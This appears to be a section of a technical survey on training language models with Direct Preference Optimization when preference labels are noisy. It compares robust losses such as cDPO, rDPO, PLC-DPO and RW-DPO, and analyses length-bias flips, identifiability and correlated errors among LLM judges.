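Meta-learning replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns how to weight pairs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, first work out what the weights would have to do. Let q be the share of noisy labels that favor answer A. If labels for A have weight g₁ and labels for B have weight g₂, the weighted DPO loss is lowest at

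m = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₁/g₂).

Weighting the labels in the right ratio cancels the effect of the flips. If 70% of people prefer A to B and the flip rate is 0.2, the share of labels favoring A is q = 0.62, and DPO converges to a margin of 0.49. Giving labels for A 1.43 times the weight of labels for B restores the correct margin of 0.85.

Finding that ratio requires solving two nested optimization problems. The inner one trains the language model on the weighted pairs, and the outer one adjusts the weighting network so that the resulting model does well on a separate set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution recovers the clean DPO optimum. The weighting network takes as input the sum and the difference of the two answers' implied rewards, and the difference stands in for the unknown true preference.

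Clean labels are expensive, so the practical method doesn't use them. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaves the answers unchanged, and rewards weights that keep the model's preference the same after the rewording. The proof requires clean labels in the outer problem, so it doesn't cover this method. Consistency is also a weak test for a shared bias. Rewording a prompt doesn't change which answer is longer, so a model that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

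### What all of these methods assume

FA-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO all treat the model's disagreement with a label as evidence against the label. This works if the model in training is right more often than the labels it contradicts. If flips are random and the model's probabilities are correct, a contradicted label is more likely flipped than genuine only when the model gives it a probability below the flip rate. The margin has to be below −1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2 and below −2.94 at 0.05, so the cleaner the data, the more certain the model must be before reversing a label makes sense. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO set their cutoffs by the spread of the margins, which doesn't measure the flip rate.

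We also can't confirm from the labels that most of them are correct. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. A model that gives most labels high weights therefore fits the data as well as an opposite model that gives most labels low weights. RW-DPO favors the first model by penalizing low weights and starting from the DPO fit. FA-DPO and RE-PO have the same symmetry and also favor the first model, by training with ordinary DPO for an initial period.

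The best argument for the premise is that neural networks learn general patterns first and memorize individual wrong labels later, a finding that *When Human Preferences Flip* cites. A model trained on noisy labels can therefore be more accurate than the labels for a while. The argument is convincing for random flips, which form no pattern, but a preference for long answers is a general pattern that a model can learn early.

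### Mistakes that confirm themselves

Because these losses use the model's own predictions to estimate which labels are flipped, an early mistake can reinforce itself. In RE-PO, for example, suppose the model has learned to favor longer answers with a margin of 2, and all annotators start with a reliability of 0.8. One annotator labels 100 pairs correctly and chooses the shorter answer in half of them. The first update lowers this annotator's reliability to 0.66, and a second update with the same model lowers it to 0.57. The reliability of an annotator who always chooses the longer answer rises to 0.97 after the first update. The model then trains mostly on the biased annotator's labels and becomes more biased.

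Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and list several safeguards. The warm-up delays corrections until the margins carry some information, and the gate holds back low-confidence ones. The first 20% of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. PLC-DPO also treats the state weights as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving pairs into whichever state gave the smallest loss. This blocks the feedback within a step, but the next step computes new weights from the updated model. Finally, the margin compares the model with a reference copy that stays frozen during training.

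Delaying corrections seems to matter. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing both the warm-up and the gate hurt PLC-DPO more than removing any other component and left it slightly worse than plain DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, removing only the warm-up made almost no difference, which suggests that the gate and the gradual schedule can provide much of the benefit without it. In FA-DPO's tests with 20% content-dependent flips, accuracy was 77–85% without a warm-up and 97–99% with one.

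To test whether PLC-DPO was merely reinforcing its own errors, Cho and colleagues compared its flip weights with an independent reward model's preferences on 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips. The reward model's preferences differed from 22.9% of the dataset's labels. PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted these mismatches with an AUROC of 0.779, meaning that 77.9% of the time, a randomly chosen pair with a mismatch had a higher flip weight than one without. Guessing would give 50%. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, the flip weight identified the injected flips with an AUROC of 0.731. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this (0.734), so early corrections were probably not causing many lasting mistakes.

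The results were weaker in a third test, in which Cho and colleagues injected flips into hard pairs. The AUROC was only 0.29 at a flip rate of 5% and reached 0.59 at 30%. At the lowest rate, the injected flips had an average flip weight of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for untouched pairs. They caution that the untouched pairs contain natural errors. Some of the hard pairs may also have been mislabeled to begin with, in which case the injected flips corrected them. Still, the results give little reason to trust PLC-DPO to identify flips among hard pairs when flips are rare.

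The reward-model check is good evidence against random drift, since a model that was only reinforcing its own random errors would be unlikely to agree with a separate reward model. It is weaker evidence against a shared bias. If the labels, the model and the reward model all favor long answers, they agree on the affected pairs, and the check counts this as a success. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the margin can mislead when the model and its frozen reference share systematic errors. They suggest a longer warm-up or more adaptive calibration for data that differs from the training distribution, but neither would help where training on biased labels keeps reinforcing the error.

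## Theory: what happens when errors share a cause

cDPO and rDPO take one fact about the errors, the overall flip rate. Two datasets with the same flip rate can need opposite corrections, and a liking for long answers is enough to produce such a pair of datasets.

### A bias toward length in 1,000 pairs

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs one answer is clearly better, so every careful labeler would choose it. In 600 pairs the better answer is also longer, and the labelers always choose it. In the other 400 the better answer is shorter, and the labelers choose the longer one 60% of the time. That makes 240 flipped labels, or 24% of all pairs.

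On the 400 pairs, the better answer wins only 40% of the labels. Assume that the model can recognize both quality and length but can't memorize single pairs. Plain DPO then gives the better answer a probability of 0.40. rDPO with the correct flip rate of 0.24 treats this share as a true preference that random flips have pulled toward one half, and it undoes the pull:

(0.40 − 0.24) / (1 − 2 × 0.24) = 0.31.

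The true value is 1, so the correction makes the error larger. cDPO pulls the share toward one half, to 0.76 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.45. This is closer to the true value, but the model still ranks the worse answer first.

If the labels had been flipped at random, the better answer would have won 76% of the labels on each of the 1,000 pairs, and rDPO would have recovered the true preferences exactly, since (0.76 − 0.24)/0.52 = 1. The table gives the probability each loss assigns to the better answer on the 400 pairs.

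| Loss | Random flips, 24% | Shared bias, 24% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| cDPO | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| rDPO and exact likelihood | 1 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid and other symmetric losses | 1 | 0 |

The losses that are most robust to random flips perform worst when errors share a cause. The sigmoid loss drives the margin to infinity in favor of whichever answer gets most of the labels, which is the worse answer on the 400 pairs.

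Errors that share a cause do damage from the first gradient step. At that point all margins are zero and every pair has a DPO weight of 0.5, so we can find the labels' combined effect by counting them. Each label pushes the model toward or away from better answers, and also toward or away from longer ones.

| Labels | Net push toward better answers | Net push toward longer answers |
|---|---|---|
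| Clean | 500 | 100 |
| 24% random flips | 260 | 52 |
| 24% flips from the length bias | 260 | 340 |

Random flips multiply the pushes toward quality and length by 0.52, so their ratio stays at five to one. The length bias also multiplies the push toward quality by 0.52, but it more than triples the push toward length. cDPO, rDPO and the bounded losses can't change the resulting ratio at the start of training because, like DPO, they give every pair the same weight when the margin is zero. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO begin with ordinary DPO, so the model has already learned to overvalue length before they start identifying suspicious labels. The labels its predictions contradict most are then the 160 correct ones that favor short answers.

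### The one-half condition

Not all content-dependent flips are this harmful. Let p be the share of labelers who prefer answer A on a particular pair, ε the flip rate on that pair and q the share of noisy labels that name A. Rearranging the formula for q gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, and the noisy majority favors the same answer as the true majority. If ε is above one half, the factor is negative, and the noisy majority favors the other answer. On the 400 pairs, ε is 0.6 and the factor is −0.2.

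Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove the general result for two-class problems in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If every item's flip rate is below one half, the classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels also has the fewest on clean labels. A method that approaches the optimum on noisy labels therefore approaches it on clean ones too, even with an ordinary loss. A classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy labels, where ρ is the highest flip rate of any item, not the average. The factor is 2.5 at ρ = 0.3 and 10 at ρ = 0.45.

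With enough data, then, even plain DPO learns the right order under the one-half condition, but it learns the wrong strength of preference, and the error differs from pair to pair. Suppose a developer wants to find the pairs on which at least 70% of people prefer A. In the noisy labels, that cutoff becomes 62% where the flip rate is 0.2 and 54% where it is 0.4, so the developer has to know every pair's flip rate. Menon and colleagues show that 50% is the only cutoff that is the same at every flip rate.

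Errors on close calls satisfy the condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who by default choose the better answer with probability σ(reward gap), so they mislabel 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 and 5% of pairs with a gap of 3. This noise has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, so it preserves even the relative strengths. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the same kind of model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ranking. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. A flip rate of 34% from close calls can thus do less harm than one of 24% from a shared bias.

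The condition assumes that a flip on a given pair is equally likely whichever answer the labeler prefers, but in preference data a length bias breaks this assumption. Suppose 65% of labelers prefer the shorter answer, but 30% of them mistakenly choose the longer one, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The shorter answer then gets only 0.65 × 0.7 = 45.5% of the labels, so the longer answer wins even though no flip rate exceeds 30%.

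The result also assumes a flexible model, as Menon and colleagues note. Suppose a model can compare answers only by length. If the shorter answer is better in 550 of 1,000 pairs, and labelers mislabel 40% of those 550 but label the rest correctly, 670 labels favor the longer answer. The model learns that longer answers are better, which is wrong for most pairs. A language model can use features other than length, but in a short training run it may still learn length before subtler features.

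Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, without the one-half condition, no method trained only on noisy labels can push its worst-case error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. They also show that minimizing the number of errors on the noisy labels already achieves the best possible bound. A more sophisticated loss can still do better on particular datasets, but it can't offer a better general guarantee. They conclude that learning requires either clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

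### Why labels can't separate bias from preference

The 1,000-pair example stipulates which answers are better. A developer who has only the labels could explain them in two ways:

- Every labeler wants the better answer, but on 400 pairs the length of the other answer misleads them 60% of the time.
- The labelers never make mistakes, and on those 400 pairs 60% of them really prefer the longer answer because they like the extra detail.

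Both explanations give every possible label the same probability, so even a million more labels from the same people would not show which is correct. The majority label on 400 pairs should be reversed if the first explanation is correct and kept if the second is.

Qu and colleagues write the general case as

q = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p),

where ε₀ is the flip rate among labelers who prefer A, ε₁ is the rate among those who prefer B, and all the quantities can vary from pair to pair. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of flip rates produces the observed q. *When Human Preferences Flip* avoids the problem only by assuming that its two-stage model of labeling is right.

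Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of labeling as identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of its labels is enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one. Identifiability depends only on how the labels are produced, so a better loss function can't restore it.

The argument predates DPO. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that if a systematic bias keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, an observer may conclude that they don't prefer it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

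Testing the model on held-out labels doesn't help if those labels contain the same bias. In the example, a model that always picks the better answer agrees with 76% of the 1,000 labels, while one that always picks the longer answer agrees with 84%. A developer who tunes a loss by cross-validation on such labels will therefore favor settings that preserve the bias. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can score almost perfectly on held-out data by using features that merely correlate with quality, yet produce poor behavior once reinforcement learning optimizes it.

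### What outside information adds

A small set of trusted labels can expose the bias if we check which answer the wrong labels favor, as well as how many are wrong. Suppose an expert relabels 100 random pairs from the example. The expert will disagree with about 24 of the original labels, all of which will favor the longer answer. If the flips were random, about 10 of the 24 would favor the longer answer and 14 the shorter one.

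The trusted sample has to include the affected pairs. Qu and colleagues prove that clean labels can repair DPO, but their proof assumes that every pair has some chance of entering the trusted set and that this chance doesn't depend on the true preference. A trusted set in which the better answer is always longer would break this assumption and contain no sign of the length bias.

Once the developer knows that length is the problem, the correction is simple. The trusted labels show a flip rate of 60% when the shorter answer is better and 0% when the longer one is. Let q now be the shorter answer's share of the labels. Its true share is

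p = (q − 0) / (1 − 0.6 − 0) = q/0.4.

This gives 0.40/0.40 = 1 on the 400 pairs and 0/0.40 = 0 on the other 600, both of which are correct. The formula comes from Menon and colleagues and requires only that the two flip rates sum to less than 1, so it can still correct for a known flip rate above one half.

The correction works because it sorts the answers by length. Averaging the two rates, as Nishimori and colleagues do for position errors, gives 0.24 again. Their symmetric losses would fail as in the table above, since their theory doesn't cover this case.

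*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* builds specific biases into a model of the person, then infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It keeps several explanations when the person's choices fit more than one. This approach depends on someone having thought of the right bias. *From Observation to Intervention* considers active intervention. With preference labels, a developer could pad an answer with empty sentences and see whether labelers change their choice. This would measure the effect of length, but the developer would still have to decide whether preferring longer answers is an error.

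### What one label can reveal about a flip

Even a developer who knows everyone's true preferences can't always tell whether a particular label is a flip. Luo and colleagues calculate the limit. Let d be the true margin on a pair, and suppose that the label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed. The best possible test then errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The best test classifies a label as flipped whenever the answer marked as preferred is the one most people reject. Its error rate is 5% at a true margin of 3, 30% at a margin of 0.85, and 50% at a margin of zero.

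Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n are enough, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, a margin at which one person in 20,000 would disagree with the rest. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of identifying all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. Real preference data has many close pairs, so exact recovery is infeasible, though a method can still find most flips on clear-cut pairs.

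### The theorems for RW-DPO and their starting condition

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can do this in a linear model, where the margin is a weighted sum of fixed features. The direction of the weights describes the relative importance of the features, and their scale describes how strong the preferences are. The theorems allow a fixed fraction of labels to be flipped, and the flips may depend on the features. As the dataset grows, the estimated direction approaches the true one, and the average error in the reliability weights goes to zero. The share of flips that RW-DPO misses and the share of correct labels that it flags also go to zero.

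No matching guarantee holds for the scale. Clear-cut pairs determine the direction, but only close calls contain information about the scale, and a flipped label on a close call looks like ordinary disagreement.

The theorems also need several conditions that are hard to meet in practice:

- True preferences must become stronger as the dataset grows, with a scale that rises faster than log n. Collecting more pairs doesn't make people more unanimous, so this is a mathematical device.
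- The cutoff for suspicion must shrink toward zero. None of the settings in the paper's experiments satisfies the main theorems' condition on the cutoff. A further result covers one of the settings used in the simulations but not the one used for the language model.
- The first DPO fit must already point in nearly the right direction.

Shared errors matter for the last condition. Luo and colleagues argue that DPO meets this condition when flips are random and features are spread symmetrically in all directions, because the flips then shrink the weights without changing their direction. Their argument assumes unlimited data. They expect it to carry over to finite samples but don't prove this.

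Content-dependent flips can break the condition even if they affect a minority of pairs. For example, a true rule for judging answers and a rival rule that gives more credit for length might disagree on only a minority of pairs. If someone flips the labels on exactly those pairs, all the labels follow the rival rule, apart from ordinary Bradley-Terry noise. DPO then moves toward the rival rule, and RW-DPO stays near it because few labels conflict with the model's preferences.

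For features spread evenly over a ball, the share of pairs on which two rules disagree is the angle between the rules divided by 180 degrees. Reversing 24% of the labels in this way can therefore turn the learned direction by 43 degrees. The consistency theorems show that RW-DPO keeps a good direction once it has one, but not that it can find one from a biased start, or even that further rounds of reweighting improve the direction.

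### Learning under noise in a limited number of steps

Im and Li ask a different question: how well do ordinary losses such as DPO, IPO and SLiC work on noisy labels if training stops early? They simplify the task so that every prompt has one of two single-token answers as its correct response. Inside the model, the prompts with each correct answer form a cluster of vectors of equal length. Their theorem says that after a limited number of gradient steps, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

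c × exp( −dγ² / [5(2 + γ)] ).

Here c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions, and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. With 4,096 dimensions, as in some Llama models, the exponential is about 0.002 at γ = 1/8 and negligible at γ = 1/2. The bound holds for random flips if the clusters are far enough apart and ε is below one half by a gap of order [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs.

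When the data are well separated, random flips do little harm to the ranking, so a robust loss can improve it only a little. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], the same dependence on ε as in the error bound for rDPO.

The theorem can't hold in general when each pair has its own flip rate and ε is set to the average, because the number of flips doesn't determine where they fall. Im and Li remark that it should apply in this case, since their proof limits the number of flipped labels. Suppose the two cluster centers are 60 degrees apart, the clusters are equally large, and 30% of the labels are flipped in one cluster and none in the other, so the average flip rate is 15%. In the first gradient step, the clean cluster pushes the affected cluster's center toward the wrong answer with a strength of cos 60° = 0.5. The affected cluster's own labels push it toward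 the right answer with a strength of only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a typical pair there comes out in the wrong order.

With random flips of 15% in both clusters, the two pushes would be 0.35 and 0.70, and the order would be correct. Later steps can repair the mistake in this example, because 30% is below 50%, but the theorem is about early training. In the 1,000-pair example, the flip rate on the affected pairs is 60%, and more training doesn't help.

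### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often respond to noisy labels by collecting several per pair and using the votes as soft labels. Shared errors make such votes look more reliable than they are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics. If k labelers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

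k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 carry the information of 5/3, or about 1.7. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ = 2.

The length bias produces almost exactly this correlation. Suppose five labelers judge the 1,000 pairs without contact, each behaving as before. Their errors have a correlation of 0.47 because all their errors fall within the same 400 pairs. On those pairs, all five choose the longer answer 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time, which makes 31 unanimous mistakes, or about 5% of all unanimous votes. If each labeler erred independently on 24% of all pairs, only 0.3% of unanimous votes would be wrong. A developer who assumed independence would give a unanimous vote a soft label of 0.997 and a target margin of 5.8, when the correct values are 0.95 and 3.0.

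Split votes are even more misleading here. The labelers never disagree when the longer answer is better, so every four-to-one vote for a longer answer favors the worse answer. About 104 pairs have such a vote, and each gets a soft label of 0.8 for the worse answer.

The effective number of votes measures only how much the average vote fluctuates, not whether it favors the correct label. On the 400 pairs, a single labeler is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be wrong about 98% of the time. Independent votes improve on a single label only if each labeler is right more than half the time on the pairs being labeled, which is the one-half condition again.

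Language models used as judges share many of their errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label from 100 human annotators as the reference. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On a preference task, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Human panels on the sentence tasks were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, but this estimate is rough because it uses ten labels per item drawn from pooled data, which hides any bias that individual annotators carry from item to item.

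Estimating each judge's reliability from the votes did not solve the problem, because judges who make the same mistakes agree with each other and so look reliable. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which uses expectation-maximization much as RE-PO does. It lowered the panel's accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in preference data. The study built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The ten judges were equivalent to 3.4 independent votes on UltraFeedback, a common source of DPO training pairs. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three frontier models from different companies were 91–93% accurate on a benchmark of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56,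 which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

Adding variety helps less than one might hope, and the evidence on what kind to add is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found almost no difference between pairs within a family and pairs across families, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different families. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent votes on the benchmark from 1.9 to 3.8, though the three-model frontier panel still had the more accurate majority vote.

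A panel of judges can be unreliable even when their average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues show that when only a few judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They therefore use a small trusted set to find out which judges fail together, then rank pairs by how much support the winner has from judges outside that group.

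## Experiments with random flips

To measure how much a robust loss helps, researchers usually add the errors themselves, so that they know the flip rate and which labels they changed. The standard test has four steps:

1. Take a preference dataset and treat its labels as correct.
2. Swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of pairs, picked at random.
3. Train a copy of the same starting model with each loss on the corrupted pairs.
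4. Compare each trained model's answers with those of a model that DPO trained on the original labels.

In the last step, a judge, usually a reward model, picks the better of two answers to each test prompt. A win rate of 50% against a model trained with DPO on clean labels means that the loss has offset the effect of the flips.

Random flips are the most favorable test for cDPO and rDPO, because they follow the noise model behind both losses and the researcher can supply the exact flip rate. Success shows that a method copes with random flips in practice, but it isn't evidence about errors that share a cause.

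### Movie reviews with 40% flips

Early results suggested that noise was very harmful. Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 points.

In the same year, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which is close to 1 for positive text. They removed near-ties by keeping only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs.

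After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, SLiC reached 0.90, DPO 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. DPO's standard deviation of 0.32 is about what it would be if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest 0, so it probably wrote mostly positive reviews and some thoroughly negative ones.

The ranking below rDPO is uncertain. DPO's average was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, and these changes are larger than the differences between the weaker losses' final scores. Label smoothing also did better when Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. The final reward was 0.87, compared with 0.78 without smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

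They also trained models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, with ε set to 0.1 in both cDPO and rDPO. Because this ε is a setting of the losses rather than a measured flip rate, the results can't show how well either loss corrects for a known amount of noise. The methods ranked in the same order as on movie reviews. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 39% for cDPO, 46% for DPO and 51% for rDPO.

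### The same losses on general chat data

Luo and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback for two passes through the data, with three random seeds at each flip rate. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer would not know. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the answers to 2,000 prompts. The table gives win rates against clean-label DPO and the share of clean held-out pairs that each model ranks in the labeled order.

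| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Ranking accuracy, mean over 10–30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.2 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.2 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 63.0 |

Averaged over the three nonzero flip rates, the win rates are 36.8% for cDPO, 40.7% for DPO, 45.3% for rDPO, 54.0% for PLC-DPO and 54.1% for RW-DPO. The last two are effectively tied, since RW-DPO's results at 30% flips had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds.

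DPO lost about 15 points at a flip rate of 30%. This decline is much gentler than the steepest one Gao and colleagues found, but they define noise more broadly, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why cDPO did worse than DPO

cDPO had the best ranking accuracy on the held-out pairs and the worst win rate. The likely reason is that it keeps the model closer to its starting copy, and on this kind of test a model has to move a long way to win. Cho and colleagues, who used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, found that the starting copy won only 21.6% of comparisons with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, DPO trained on clean labels for one epoch won only 37.8% against DPO trained for two. Halving the training thus cost 12 points without a single added flip, nearly as much as flipping 30% of the labels.

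Random flips also shrink the margins, and cDPO shrinks them further. At a flip rate of 30%, on pairs where everyone prefers the same answer, DPO's margin settles at 0.85 and cDPO's at 0.32. A smaller margin with the right sign doesn't lower ranking accuracy, but it means that training changes what the model writes by less.

The timing of the differences fits this account, because the losses separated only in the second epoch, when the margins had grown. After one epoch, the average win rates against two-epoch clean-label DPO were 29.3% for cDPO, 30.0% for DPO and 30.4% for rDPO. While margins are small, each of these losses gives every pair about the same weight. That weight differs between losses by a constant factor, but the recipe that Luo and colleagues adopted uses AdamW, which largely cancels such factors.

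### Why rDPO recovered only part of the loss

At a flip rate of 10%, rDPO regained 3.5 of the 4.1 points that DPO had lost. At 30%, it regained 5.5 of 15.5. On movie reviews, it regained all the lost points at 40%.

The review task takes very little information to learn. By rDPO's error bound, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips provide about as much information as 400 clean ones, and 400 clear-cut pairs may well be enough to learn that positive reviews are preferred. Because all the pairs concern this same preference, the errors that rDPO makes on flipped pairs cancel. The score also has a ceiling, so a model that writes overly positive reviews still gets 0.99.

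UltraFeedback covers many kinds of requests, and an answer can be better for many reasons. By the same bound, its 19,852 pairs are equivalent to about 12,700 clean ones at a flip rate of 10% and about 3,200 at 30%. These figures are rough, but they show why a loss that is correct on average can't restore the information the flips removed. A model that trains on every pair twice can also begin to memorize individual labels, and rDPO doesn't prevent this.

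### PLC-DPO's own tests

Cho and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each pair with a fixed probability and gave every method the same corrupted dataset. Their main noise test used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, and compared each method against DPO trained on clean labels. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on two other preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. In those tests, they compared against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so a method's win rate can rise with the flip rate simply because DPO gets worse.

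| Method | Vicuna, 5% flips | Vicuna, 30% flips | Nectar, 30% flips | ORPO-mix, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 49.4 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 31.3 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 33.8 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 61.9 | 72.3 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO stand out, perhaps because the shared recipe sets β to 0.01, which makes margins small. For two pairs with margins of 0.3 and −0.3, Dr. DPO at its default setting weights the first only 1.35 times as much as the second. With β = 0.1, the same model would have margins of 3 and −3, and the ratio would be about 20. Small margins also affect RE-PO, because its estimate of whether a label is correct then barely differs from pair to pair. PLC-DPO and ROPO avoid this problem: PLC-DPO standardizes the margins first, and ROPO's filter drops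 the pairs with the highest losses, however small the differences are. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the choice of β rather than the principle behind each loss.

The Vicuna figures are also imprecise. With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 points. Random seeds add more variation. On data without added flips, three DPO runs had an average win rate of 41.3% against the first of the three, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. ROPO's win rate rose from 55% to 65% when the flip rate went from 10% to 20%, but this is more likely due to chance than to a benefit of noise.

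PLC-DPO's lead over clean-label DPO is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and Luo and colleagues provide a partial check. Although they were promoting a rival method, RW-DPO, they ran PLC-DPO with its published settings and found it as good as their own. Both methods looked weaker after one epoch. Against two-epoch clean-label DPO, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% without flips to 32.6% at a flip rate of 30%, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%. Clean-label DPO reached 37.8% after one epoch, so neither method had made up for the noise at the highest flip rate by that point.

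The amount of training may explain the difference from the Vicuna test. One epoch was about 310 updates for Luo and colleagues and about 1,000 for Cho and colleagues, who used a larger part of UltraFeedback. Both methods use the model's own margins to assess labels, and these margins take time to become informative.

### Which method is "rDPO" in the PLC-DPO paper?

The weakest method in the Vicuna test at a flip rate of 30% is labeled rDPO, but it may not be the loss by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan. Cho and colleagues cite Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' paper as related work, but in their list of baselines they cite a different paper for rDPO. That 2024 paper, by Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn, is about separating length from quality and introduced the length-regularized method R-DPO. The appendix gives neither a formula nor a flip rate for the baseline.

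The results don't settle which method the baseline was. A method without noise correction could easily fall to 26.9%, and Luo and colleagues found that the real rDPO was never more than a fraction of a point worse than DPO. But their two-epoch runs used the true flip rate, and rDPO with a badly chosen rate might do much worse. Until someone identifies the baseline, its scores are not evidence for or against the flip-rate correction.

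### Flipped labels in safety data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *CompassDPO* on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels mark the safer answer. After the first 30% of training, their method mixes the reversed label into the loss for the few pairs in each batch that the model contradicts most, with an average mixing weight of at most 0.3. It also reduces the influence of the pairs with the highest losses in the batch, by default the top 30%, by lowering those losses part of the way toward the cutoff.

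They used Pythia-2.8B for the runs with flips. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge counted unsafe answers.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
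| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that CompassDPO degrades more gracefully than the other methods. Its win rate fell the most, by 4.8 percentage points compared with 2.4 for DPO, but DPO had gained little over the 40.2% win rate of the model before preference training. Flips erased about 60% of DPO's gain and 24% of CompassDPO's.

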